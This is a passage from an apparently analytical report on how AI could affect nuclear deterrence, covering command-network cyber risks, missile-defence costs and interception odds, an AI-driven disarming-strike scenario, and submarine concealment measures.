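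Patching and separate networks also make it hard for an attacker to know whether a plan will still work when it is needed. The attacker cannot test it on the real network, and a routine update may remove the flaw it depends on. Suppose a plan needs secret access to three systems, and each system has a 5 per cent chance each month of being closed by the defender, perhaps without the defender noticing the intrusion. After a year, the chance that all three are still open is only 16 per cent. AI could help the attacker find replacements faster, but defenders can use the same tools to find and close the flaws first.

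An attacker could also leave the network running and feed it false information. In 1979 a training tape set off a false warning of a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a failed computer chip set off another. The Pentagon responded with guidance calling for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar, so an attacker would have to deceive both in a consistent way.

Shanahan, a retired American general, is more worried about misleading information reaching decision-makers indirectly. A mistake by an AI system used for ordinary intelligence work might shape a nuclear decision without the decision-makers knowing that AI was involved, and an adversary might circulate fake recordings of leaders during a crisis. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its command network, but Hays sees growing momentum towards doing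 so in the United States. These concerns are more about a mistaken launch than about a failure to retaliate.

### Why interception favours the side that fires

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides a long-range missile's flight into three phases. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the engines burn and produce a bright plume. In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. In the terminal phase, they fall through the atmosphere in less than a minute, so interceptors for that phase must be very close to what they protect.

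Midcourse interception allows the most time, but the defence has to tell warheads from decoys. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, calls this problem unsolved after decades of work. AI could help if warheads and decoys differ in something sensors can measure, such as temperature or the way they wobble. But the side that fires can disguise its warheads to resemble the decoys, and the designers of the defence's software may not see those decoys until the attack.

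Cost also favours the side launching the missiles. An American ship-launched SM-3 Block IIA interceptor costs nearly $30 million, and a cautious commander will fire more than one at each target. Adding a decoy balloon to a missile, or another warhead if there is room, costs far less.

### Today's interceptors

The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) lists 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles, and CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* lists 40 of them in Alaska and four in California. The United States built them to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, not a Russian or Chinese attack. Lamb (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal*, estimates that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over 70 years.

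The interceptors have hit their targets in 57 per cent of tests, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which supports missile defence. The figure is cited in *Hubble, bubble, toil, and trouble* by the Global Network Against Weapons and Nuclear Power in Space, a campaign group that opposes missile defence and says the test targets were highly contrived. Wasserbly reports in *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says* that two interceptors successfully attacked a single long-range target in a test on 25 March 2019. That test did not resemble an attack by dozens of missiles.

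Israel's Iron Dome has a higher claimed success rate, at 80 to 90 per cent, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* points out that it faces simple short-range rockets. The American Physical Society's panel considered only North Korean attacks of one or ten missiles, and left out multiple and manoeuvring warheads. It still judged American capabilities to be low and likely to remain so for 15 years. A replacement interceptor is 18 months behind schedule and due by 2030, according to Defense One's *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (2026).

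### Interceptors in orbit

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is meant to include interceptors in orbit that hit missiles during the boost phase, before they release any decoys. But satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any given moment nearly all of the interceptors would be too far from a launch site to hit a missile in time.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a shield matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the details. Firing two interceptors at each of ten missiles requires 20 satellites within reach, and keeping that many in position takes a constellation of 7,800, or 390 in orbit for each one in position. The satellites last about five years, so the Pentagon would need roughly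 30,000 of them over two decades. They alone would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile the constellation could engage at once. Launches account for less than 5 per cent of that, so cheaper interceptors would reduce the total far more than cheaper rockets would.

CBO had to guess at the design because the Pentagon refused its requests for briefings. Tom Karako, a missile-defence specialist quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), questions CBO's assumptions about the number and type of interceptors. The Pentagon puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* cites an analyst whose estimates run from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion. But the price does not affect CBO's finding that a large Russian or Chinese attack, using missiles those countries already have, could overwhelm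 even the $1.2 trillion system.

AI could help space-based missile defence most by speeding up the decision to fire. Stein, Lewis and Lair, in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, model how the size of a constellation depends on the missile's burn time, the interceptor's speed, and the delay before the interceptor sets off. If the interceptor travels at 4 kilometres a second and the missile burns for 190 seconds, the interceptor can reach targets 580 kilometres away with a 45-second delay and 700 kilometres away with a 15-second delay. For missiles launched from one small area, the number of satellites needed falls with the square of that distance, so the shorter delay reduces the number by about 31 per cent.

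The adversary can more than cancel that saving. If its new missiles burn out in 100 seconds, the interceptor's reach drops to 340 kilometres even with the 15-second delay, and the number of satellites needed more than quadruples. Stein and colleagues cite an estimate that such a missile would need to be only 5 per cent heavier. They also warn that a 15-second delay leaves people no time to decide, so the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

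Wright adds that an adversary could launch many missiles together from one place, or shoot down a few satellites beforehand to open a gap. The contractor Booz Allen Hamilton proposed up to 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kilograms each, which Wright found too light to carry the necessary fuel.

Golden Dome is at an early stage. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that 12 contractors have passed ground tests and that flight tests of the orbital interceptors will begin in 2027. The first stage, due by 2028, will link existing systems to defend against attacks by countries such as North Korea and surprise attacks on American leaders. Defending leaders would also make the American command network safer. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests checked command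 software and the links between sensors and weapons. In November 2026 officials said work was continuing despite a temporary federal budget, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

The orbital layer may never be built. The general in charge told Congress that the Pentagon will not produce boost-phase interceptors if they prove unaffordable. CBO estimates that the system would cost $448 billion without those interceptors (Defense One, 2026).

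### How many warheads get through

Suppose a country has 400 warheads on long-range missiles, and a first strike destroys 95 per cent of them. The table shows the average number of warheads that would get through each of four shields, in an attack by all 400 and in a retaliation by the remaining 20. In the last column, each of the 20 travels with nine decoys that the sensors cannot tell from a warhead.

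| Shield | Full attack: 400 warheads | Retaliation: 20 warheads | Retaliation: 20 warheads, nine decoys each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 interceptors, each 57% likely to hit | 375 | 3 | 17 |
| 44 interceptors, each 90% likely to hit | 360 | 0.2 | 16 |
| 200 interceptors, each 57% likely to hit | 286 | under 0.01 | 9 |
| 200 interceptors, each 90% likely to hit | 220 | almost none | 2 |

The calculation assumes that the interceptors are spread as evenly as possible over the targets, that all of them are within range, and that one miss does not make another more likely. The last assumption favours the shield, because a design fault or an unfamiliar decoy could make all the interceptors miss. But a damaged force might fire its weapons a few at a time, which would let the shield's operators see which shots had missed and fire again.

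Today's 44 interceptors, at their test hit rate, would have about a 3 per cent chance of stopping all 20 warheads. At a 90 per cent hit rate, the chance would be 85 per cent. The decoys change the result more than either a higher hit rate or more interceptors. With decoys, even 200 interceptors at a 90 per cent hit rate would have only a 12 per cent chance of stopping every warhead.

### Grading the two routes, alone and together

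The threat to command networks is significant but limited until the late 2030s. It is at the lower end of that range for the United States and Russia, which have many routes for sending orders and ways to retaliate if their leaders die. It is also at the lower end for Britain, whose submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed. The threat is probably moderate for China and higher for Pakistan and North Korea, since smaller countries are likely to have fewer command posts and links. Confidence in these last three estimates is low because the countries' networks are largely secret. AI is making attacks easier, and a government that found foreign software inside its launch communications should immediately raise its estimate of the threat to its own network.

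As with submarines and launchers, the more serious risk for the larger powers is a mistake in a conventional war, because conventional and nuclear forces often use the same satellites and networks.

American missile defence cannot stop a full Russian or Chinese attack, and nothing now under development is likely to change that before the late 2030s. The threat to their forces still belongs at the lower end of the middle grade because missile defence affects what both countries build. Stein and colleagues report that in 2017 Russia tested a missile that gives each warhead its own small motor, so that one interceptor cannot destroy them all. Putin has also suggested that the new Sarmat missile could avoid American defences by flying over the South Pole. The American Physical Society's panel observes that a shield protects decisively only when it is nearly perfect, but feeds an arms race immediately.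 The threat is in the middle of the grade for North Korea, whose few long-range missiles the 44 American interceptors were built to stop.

These threats are more dangerous in combination. If a cyberattack kept orders from reaching half of the 20 surviving warheads in the example, the missile defence would face only ten and could fire at least four interceptors at each. Its chance of stopping them all would rise from 3 to about 76 per cent, even though the interceptors were no better. But if each of the ten had nine good decoys, seven or eight warheads would still get through.

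This combination matters only after a first strike has reduced the rival to a few dozen warheads. Russia is unlikely to fall that low, so its combined grade stays at the lower end. China could fall that low, since one of the CSIS cases for 2035 leaves its land-based force with fewer than 30 working warheads. That puts the combined threat at the upper end of the middle grade unless China's submarines survive and its missiles carry good decoys. The combined threat to North Korea's ability to strike the United States is on the border of the top grade, but North Korea's shorter-range missiles would still threaten Seoul, which the 44 interceptors do not protect.

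## Judging what a large lead in AI would change

The grades so far assume that a state will notice when its nuclear forces become easier to destroy and will have time to respond. But if a large lead in AI let a country design and build weapons several times faster than its rivals, it might finish a disarming force before they finished their countermeasures.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes one of the boldest versions of this claim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that if AI improves explosively, a lead of "mere months could be decisive", even against nuclear deterrents. According to Goldstein and Salib, Aschenbrenner expects advanced sensors to find the weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. That scenario is too vague to test, but Pimpale's version is far more specific and relies mostly on technology engineers already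 understand.

### From an AI lead to a disarming strike

Pimpale's argument has four premises:

1. AI greatly reduces the time and cost of developing and building military equipment.
2. Systems that governments know how to build but cannot afford, such as vast satellite constellations and missile shields, become affordable.
3. The leading country improves its systems faster than its rival can find ways around them.
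4. The leader can therefore field a disarming force two to five years after its lead becomes large enough.

In this scenario, set some time between 2032 and 2038, AI does most programming and nearly all routine office work, while engineers run experiments and handle the tasks it still does badly. The AI does not have to be superintelligent. Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could attempt such a breakout, and treats Russia only as a possible target.

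The attack comes as a surprise in peacetime, when only a few submarines are in unknown positions. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast arrive in under ten minutes, but Pimpale estimates that the target's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order retaliation. Better accuracy lets the attacker use much smaller warheads, which might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make the attacker's leaders more willing to strike. A missile shield with about 100,000 interceptors in orbit then has to stop whatever survives, perhaps a few dozen missiles.

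Pimpale uses a cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker has the cost advantage. If AI cuts the cost of the leader's interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the advantage shifts to the defender.

### Science may outrun the shipyard

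AI has already made some research much faster. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, compares recent results with earlier rates of progress. At those rates, scientists would not have predicted the shapes of complex proteins as accurately as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations, a gain that faster computers alone would not have provided until 2045. Pimpale notes that OpenAI has also made discoveries in mathematics and physics.

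Progress has been fastest on problems that a computer can work on and whose answers are easy to check. The Los Alamos paper includes finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles among these problems. It is doubtful that this belongs there, because only trials at sea against quiet submarines would show that a method works.

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), is stronger in its argument about timing. Defence planners have relied on weapons development and scientific progress moving at compatible speeds, and AI could make science outpace weapons development. Construction of the first Columbia submarine formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. In the paper's scenario, by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, so the 2030s bring a century's worth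 of progress. By 2040, before the last of the 12 Columbias had deployed, the science would be about 50 years ahead of where planners had expected it to be when the submarines retired.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, and because Jason Pruet helped write both papers, the second is not independent support for the first. Faster research also cannot make a submarine's faint sound carry farther through water. Still, many AI experts consider tenfold acceleration plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

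### How much time and money AI could save

Pimpale bases the forecast of cheaper weapons partly on the financial accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes to manufacturing and launches.

If AI made all research, administration and sales free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their present level. A tenfold reduction would also require the cost of production and launches to fall by 68 to 80 per cent. Some of that fall is possible because suppliers' prices include engineering and paperwork too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. But AI will do less to reduce the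 price of metal, propellant and test ranges.

A rule called Amdahl's law sets a similar limit on time. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If design, software and paperwork take up half of a ten-year weapons programme and AI does them ten times faster, the programme still takes five and a half years. Even if AI did that half instantly, five years of testing, factory building and production would remain. A two-year breakout would therefore also require much faster physical work. Better robots, which Pimpale's cost forecast does not assume, would make the short end of the two-to-five-year estimate more believable.

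Militaries also have to adopt what engineers produce. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. A rival with worse AI but better factories might field new weapons sooner. Pimpale accepts that slower AI progress would favour China because of its industrial capacity.

### Checking the 100,000 interceptors

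Pimpale estimates that 100,000 orbital interceptors might cost about $20 billion. Half of that is for launches, assuming that each interceptor weighs one tonne and that fully reusable rockets bring the launch price down to $100 a kilogram. At today's price of about $1,600 a kilogram, launches alone would cost $160 billion. The other half assumes that each interceptor costs $100,000 to build, but a 1988 American estimate for a similar design is equivalent to $0.88 million to $1.47 million each in today's money.

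The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for Golden Dome is higher still, at about $25 million per satellite, including launch. Even if costs fell tenfold, 100,000 satellites would cost about $250 billion, and they would need replacing about every five years. The $20 billion figure is therefore far too optimistic unless AI reduces costs by a factor of more than 100.

But the leader might need far fewer. Pimpale assumes that it could take 10,000 interceptors in orbit to stop one missile, and ten times as many to stop ten missiles fired from the same place. The Budget Office uses a lower ratio of 7,800 interceptors for ten missiles, with two fired at each. At that ratio, about 15,600 could engage all 20 missiles from one American submarine. At a tenth of the Budget Office's price, they would cost about $39 billion every five years, which a superpower could afford. If each interceptor had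 an independent 90 per cent chance of hitting, the shield would have an 82 per cent chance of stopping all 20 missiles.

The premise that AI could make a shield affordable is therefore more plausible than it seems from Pimpale's own price. The country facing the shield could still disrupt the plan with faster-burning missiles, which would more than quadruple the number of interceptors needed, or by firing from two submarines close together.

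Production would also take time. To launch 100,000 one-tonne interceptors in three years, factories would have to finish about 90 a day, and a rocket carrying 100 tonnes would have to fly almost every day. Even the smaller constellation would need about 14 new interceptors a day. Pimpale expects the whole missile defence to take three to five years to build and acknowledges that much manufacturing know-how exists only in workers' experience, where AI cannot easily learn it.

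### Surprise is hard to combine with a huge build-up

The attack Pimpale considers most feasible depends on surprise, but it also needs a missile shield that would be highly conspicuous. A rival that saw thousands of interceptors go into orbit would have years to send out more submarines, disperse its launchers and prepare to fire on warning. By the time the shield was ready, the rival's forces would no longer be in their peacetime positions.

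Pimpale recognises this problem and says missile defence fits better with open coercion than with a surprise attack. A leader could instead disguise military satellites as a commercial constellation, which is one reason Pimpale recommends developing ways to inspect suspicious spacecraft. But espionage could expose the disguise, and the leader would find it hard to test the system realistically without attracting attention.

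Other nuclear powers make the task harder. Britain and France have promised to treat an attack on the United States as an attack on themselves, so China might have to disarm three countries at once. An American attack on China would leave Russia's arsenal intact. Pimpale largely sets the smaller nuclear powers aside for reasons of space, but a real attacker would have to account for them.

### How long a rival might stay exposed

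Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who generally expect deterrence to survive, concede most of the principle behind Pimpale's argument. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, dangerous "windows of vulnerability" could open, either because AI improves from below human level to far above it within months or simply because a government responds slowly. Lalwani said such rapid progress could "really change the calculus" on deterrence, and that governments should take it seriously even if they think it unlikely.

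The table shows how such a window could arise. It assumes that the defender notices the threat one year after the leader begins its breakout and immediately starts to respond. The ten- and eleven-year figures come from the Los Alamos paper's accounts of warheads and the first Columbia submarine.

| Defender's response | Time to complete | Exposed for, if breakout takes 2 years | Exposed for, if breakout takes 5 years |
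|---|---|---|---|
| Netting over roads, decoys, faster launchers | 1 year | no time | no time |
| A modest change to a warhead | 10 years | 9 years | 6 years |
| A new class of submarine | 11 years | 10 years | 7 years |

A defender may therefore keep up with a much more advanced rival if it can rely on cheap, simple measures, but not if it needs a new submarine. Hidden progress in software is more dangerous, because a defender cannot respond to a threat it has not noticed.

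Winter-Levy and Lalwani think some limits would remain after even a very sudden leap in AI. AI cannot change the laws of physics, and governments would still need time to test new systems, revise their plans and persuade leaders to take an enormous gamble. Winter-Levy also mentions Edward Geist's argument that some of the problems may be too complex for any computer to solve, but hesitates to go that far. Winter-Levy calls how long the political and institutional limits would last "an unknowable question".

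### Does the faster side always win?

Pimpale expects the leader to defeat each countermeasure faster than its rival can invent another. Speed may not be enough, because the leader must defeat every important countermeasure, including those its rival has kept secret. If it has a 90 per cent chance of defeating each of five independent countermeasures, it has only a 59 per cent chance of defeating them all. The political scientist James Fearon, whose argument Rendall and colleagues summarise, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attacks and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

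Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons are simple by modern standards and are not on networks that an attacker could hack directly. The systems that transmit launch orders may be more vulnerable. A desperate state might also threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and damage the global climate, which no missile shield could prevent. Goldstein and Salib consider such measures extremely dangerous and are unsure whether AI would break deterrence.

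Winter-Levy points out that a state could also avoid a missile shield by using underwater drones, such as Russia's nuclear-armed Poseidon. Pimpale replies that Poseidon can attack only targets near the coast, where the leader could place active sonar and ordinary torpedoes. That may be right, but these coastal defenses would be another large system that had to work the first time.

The premise about speed also depends on the lead lasting. Pimpale puts America's lead over China in AI at about seven months, and secrets leak quickly between companies. If China always got the same AI seven months later, and both countries used it to build weapons, America's advantage would be brief. But if research became ten times faster, seven months would produce nearly six years of ordinary scientific progress. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the size of the capability gap matters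 more than who reaches a milestone first. A gap that kept widening would be much more dangerous than a fixed one.

### Acting against a rival's AI programme

A state that expects to lose its second-strike capability has a reason to act before its rival's new weapons are ready. It could restrict the rival's supply of chips, steal its AI models, sabotage the training of new ones or, at the extreme, attack its data centres. Pimpale estimates that combining several kinds of cyberattack might delay the leader by several months. That could erase a seven-month lead, but it is a short delay compared with a five-year breakout.

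These measures work best early, when the threat is least certain. Pimpale argues that once a company has trained a model it can run it cheaply, so bombing data centres later would achieve little. That argument is less convincing if weapons research needs huge numbers of AI agents working at once, because they would need data centres too. Iran has already carried out such attacks, bombing Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

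An attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centres would be far more dangerous. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington. Missiles heading for them might look like an attempt to kill the country's leaders, and warning systems cannot tell whether the warheads are nuclear. Pimpale therefore recommends building important AI sites in remote places.

Specialists disagree about how likely such an attack is. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival's AI was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. The Cold War powers had years to develop rules and habits that made their rivalry safer, but AI could change the balance within weeks or months.

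A RAND researcher takes the opposite view in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is also unlikely to be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. These are strong arguments against a deliberate campaign to destroy a rival's AI industry, but they do not rule out sabotage, or a smaller attack by frightened leaders who misjudge the consequences.

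Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, identify three doubts that should make a threatened state hesitate. It may not be sure that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten the state's survival. If the state gave each a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would put the chance of such a threat at one in eight. That might be too low to justify a war that could turn nuclear. Convincing statements of restraint could reduce it further, but Patell and Guest warn that promises are hard to believe when the country making them may soon be much stronger and could later have different leaders.

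Making AI programmes harder to cripple would also reduce the temptation to attack them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend this instead of an all-out race. The logic resembles that of a survivable nuclear force, but a leader whose AI programme is safe from attack can also continue its breakout undisturbed.

### What would justify the highest grade

The threat from a large AI lead is significant but limited until the late 2030s. AI may well make a shield against a few surviving missiles affordable, but no public evidence shows that it can find submarines across an ocean, build such a shield in two or three years, or keep a rival from responding. This grade is less certain than those for the individual forces because it depends on how fast AI improves, and AI has already improved faster than many experts forecast.

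Even at this grade, the side with weaker AI could lose a lot. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with far better AI to win more proxy wars, in which nuclear powers back opposing sides without fighting each other directly. If the United States fell behind, it might lose much of its influence abroad but still be able to deter an invasion of its own territory.

The table lists observations that would support a higher grade. The numbers are rough guides based on the calculations above.

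| What to watch | Consistent with "significant but limited" | Would point towards the end of deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an orbital interceptor, including launch | tens of millions of dollars | $2.5 million or less |
| Interceptors in orbit | up to a few thousand | more than 15,000, with regular replacements |
| Time from a new design to large-scale deployment | a decade or more | two or three years, in several programmes |
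| Tracking of submarines | occasional success near ports | whole fleets followed for months |
| Lead in AI | months, with secrets leaking | years, and growing |
| Rival's countermeasures | the leader needs years to overcome them | the leader repeatedly overcomes them within months |

A government should raise the grade to "deterrence-ending" if the leader could find nearly all of the rival's hidden weapons and stop the few it missed, and the rival could not restore its second strike before the leader was ready to attack. No single observation would be enough to justify that change. Cheap interceptors would not end deterrence if several submarines could still fire together, and better tracking would matter less if a rival could quickly change how its submarines operated. The government should start emergency measures well before it raises the grade, since the table shows that replacing a submarine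 or warhead could take longer than the breakout itself.

Outsiders could see most changes in price, production and launches, but they would probably miss a leap in software or a secret method of tracking submarines. Lalwani therefore advises governments to employ people who understand advanced AI and can work out what it means for nuclear policy, and to bring nuclear specialists together with the companies building the most capable models.

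## Investing in hiding

A new class of submarine takes more than a decade to field, while crews can hang nets over a road within a year. Both make real weapons harder to find, but specialists disagree about how much such spending can achieve. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* describes one group that thinks the side searching for weapons has an inherent advantage, and another that thinks sensible investments can keep even small arsenals survivable. How well hiding works depends largely on which sensors a particular rival has.

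The table compares the main options. The times are rough estimates where no programme gives a date. Governments rarely publish what they spend on hiding mobile launchers, so most of the costs for land-based options are unknown.

| Measure | Time to field | Published cost | Works against | Does little against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quieter class of submarine | 10 years or more | $8.6 billion for the first Columbia | passive sonar | surveillance of ports |
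| Better submarine maintenance | months to years | none | passive sonar | surveillance of ports |
| More boats on patrol | months with existing boats, a decade with new ones | about $29 billion per Columbia over its life | any search that has to find the whole fleet | a discovery that exposes every boat |
| Guard sensors and drones near home | about 5 years | about $300 million for one Chinese network | attack submarines and underwater drones | seabed microphones outside the guarded sea |
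| More frequent dispersal | months | none | satellite images of garrisons | drones overhead, phone data |
| Tunnels and shelters | several years | none | all satellites, while the launcher is inside | images of construction work and entrances |
| Nets over roads | about a year | none | optical satellites, and partly radar and heat sensors | ground sensors beside the road |
| Faster launchers | a year or more | none | weapons aimed at a last known position | moving-target radar |
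| Moving between satellite passes | weeks | none | a small number of satellites | near-continuous coverage, drones |
| Fewer radio emissions | weeks to months | none | interception of signals | cameras and radar |

### Quieter submarines

Builders make a submarine quieter by isolating its machinery from the hull and reducing the noise of its propeller. Cutting a submarine's noise to a quarter roughly halves the distance at which passive sonar can detect it, so a random search takes about twice as long. In Stefanick's example of ten American attack submarines looking for five missile submarines, the time needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding all five would rise from 287 days to about 570. That would offset the advantage of an AI program able to detect signals a quarter as strong.

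The benefit of further quieting shrinks as submarines get quieter and the oceans get noisier. Stefanick expects new designs to shorten detection ranges only slightly over the next 20 years, and thinks good maintenance will matter more. Even an expensive submarine can become noisy again if skilled technicians don't maintain its machinery. Coatings that absorb sonar pulses also help, because hunters rely more on active sonar as submarines become harder to hear.

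China has more to gain from quieting than the United States does. CSIS describes China's present missile submarines as two orders of magnitude noisier than American and Russian ones. That may be too high, since Stefanick cites a Chinese source from the early 2000s that rates the class as quiet as an older type of American attack submarine. If CSIS is right, closing the gap would cut to a tenth the distance at which hunters can hear a Chinese submarine and make a random search take ten times as long. In *Statement for the Record*, Erickson (2026) expects the next class, the Type 096, to be China's first truly survivable missile submarine, perhaps even in the open ocean. The Pentagon expected it to enter service in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

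Submarines can hide by patrolling slowly and deep, which requires no new purchases. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a submarine moving at 5 knots (about 9 km/h) at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable surface waves, so better image-recognition software would not help find it in radar satellite images. However, radio signals reach only a short way into seawater, so a deep submarine has to trail an antenna or come up to receive orders.

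None of these measures is likely to alarm a rival in a crisis, because they require no sudden movement and threaten nobody's weapons.

### More boats on patrol

A navy can keep more submarines at sea by building more, giving each one two crews or shortening repairs. The benefit depends on how hard each boat is to find. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of destroying each boat, its chance of destroying every boat at sea falls from 50 per cent with one on patrol to 25 per cent with two and 6 per cent with four. If it has a 90 per cent chance against each, its chances of destroying them all are 90, 81 and 66 per cent. Extra boats are therefore a poor substitute for quiet ones, and they add almost nothing if a single breakthrough in detection exposes the whole class.

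Longer patrols can also keep more submarines at sea at once, but each submarine then spends more time relying on a few radio channels for contact with its commanders. An enemy may be trying to cut those channels, and a submarine that has lost contact may not know that a ceasefire has begun. For countries that normally store warheads apart from their missiles, such as China, longer armed patrols also mean giving a crew control of nuclear weapons for months.

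A sudden increase in submarine patrols is more dangerous than a gradual one. Satellites can see a port emptying, and a rival may conclude that the country expects to fight. A navy that raises its normal patrol rate in peacetime has less need to rush submarines to sea in a crisis.

### What the Columbia class costs

The United States is replacing its 14 Ohio-class missile submarines with 12 Columbia-class boats. In November 2020 the Navy awarded a $9.4 billion contract to start building the first two, according to Shephard Media's *Latest GAO report on Columbia class focuses on supplier base*. Defense One (2024) reported an estimated cost of $8.6 billion for the first boat and said the Government Accountability Office (GAO) expected overruns more than six times as large as the builder did. The Navy also needs much of the money years ahead. Its proposed budget for fiscal year 2025 included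 $3.3 billion to finish paying for the second boat and $6.2 billion in advance for later ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program*.

19FortyFive's *The Navy’s New $348 Billion Columbia-Class Nuclear Missile Submarine Is In Trouble* cites the broadest cost figure, about $348 billion over the life cycle, or $29 billion per boat. If the Columbias spend the same share of time on patrol as the Ohios do now, seven to nine of the 12 will be at sea at any time, and each boat kept at sea will cost $39–50 billion over the life of the programme. Better maintenance that put one more boat on patrol would therefore add as much patrolling as building one or two more submarines.

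The programme is also late. In 2024 GAO reported that the first boat would arrive between October 2028 and February 2029, 12 to 16 months behind schedule, a delay that could endanger the plan to have it operational in 2030. The Navy's acting chief later told the Senate to expect it in March 2029, according to Shephard Media's *US Navy foresees additional delays in the Columbia Class programme*. 19FortyFive blames much of the delay on a shortage of about 140,000 skilled workers. Later boats may be late too, since GAO finds that Navy and Coast Guard shipbuilding has fallen short of expectations for two decades.

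Most of this money preserves a protection that the United States already has. The Columbias should be somewhat quieter than the Ohios, but no safer in port. Because they can hide without help, they will not need escorts across the ocean, and the Navy can keep using its other ships and aircraft elsewhere. A legislator worried about AI in the next five years would get more from spending on repair yards, port defences and reliable communications than from trying to speed up the new class.

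### Guarding submarines near home

Stefanick mainly argues that new undersea technology will help the side protecting missile submarines more than the side hunting them. A country defending its own waters can connect seabed sensors to the shore by cable, service its drones in nearby ports, and use loud active sonar without worrying about giving itself away. AI should also help the defender more. Its fixed sensors record the same stretch of sea continuously, and it knows where its own vessels were at the time, so its software has better examples to learn from. An intruder has to collect its data secretly, in waters it visits only occasionally.

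A missile submarine can also steer past its own country's sensors, so that a pursuer must either follow and risk detection or give up the chase. Cold War analysts called this delousing.

Even a few fixed sensors could do a lot to protect a missile submarine. Suppose an attack submarine searches at random and can detect the missile submarine from 10 kilometres away. Suppose also that each sensor can detect the attack submarine from 5 kilometres, the upper end of the range Stefanick reports for one kind of active sonar in the Yellow Sea. Two sensors in the patrol area would then have an even chance of detecting the attack submarine before it finds its target. Six sensors would raise the chance to 75 per cent, and 18 would raise it to 90 per cent. The size of the area does not affect these odds, because a larger area delays both kinds of detection equally. But the attack submarine could improve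 its odds by mapping the sensors in advance, and the defender still has to respond after detecting it.

Russia is developing a seabed system called Harmony and has placed part of a related sonar as far as 160 kilometres offshore. In 2017, Chinese state media revealed a plan to spend more than 2 billion renminbi, about $300 million, over five years on a surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. That is less than 4 per cent of the estimated price of the first Columbia submarine, but it excludes the ships and aircraft that would pursue whatever the network detected. Erickson counts seven Chinese ocean surveillance ships launched since 2017.

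Drones are well suited to guarding submarines because they can recharge nearby. Stefanick thinks that, for similar spending, China could keep far more underwater drones guarding its submarines than the United States could keep hunting those submarines. A Russian design, the Surrogat, has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres and could search with active sonar while the submarine it escorts stays silent. Smaller robots can check a submarine's hull for tracking beacons. Remote-controlled mines can threaten intruders near a port, but an enemy could lay mines there too, so the defender has to survey the seabed regularly.

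The argument is strong for fleets that stay close to home but much weaker in the open ocean, because no country could spread guard sensors over tens of millions of square kilometres. Guard forces help American submarines mainly as they leave port, and the Navy already escorts them to where they can safely dive. Britain and France, with so few boats at sea, could benefit more from guard sensors near their bases.

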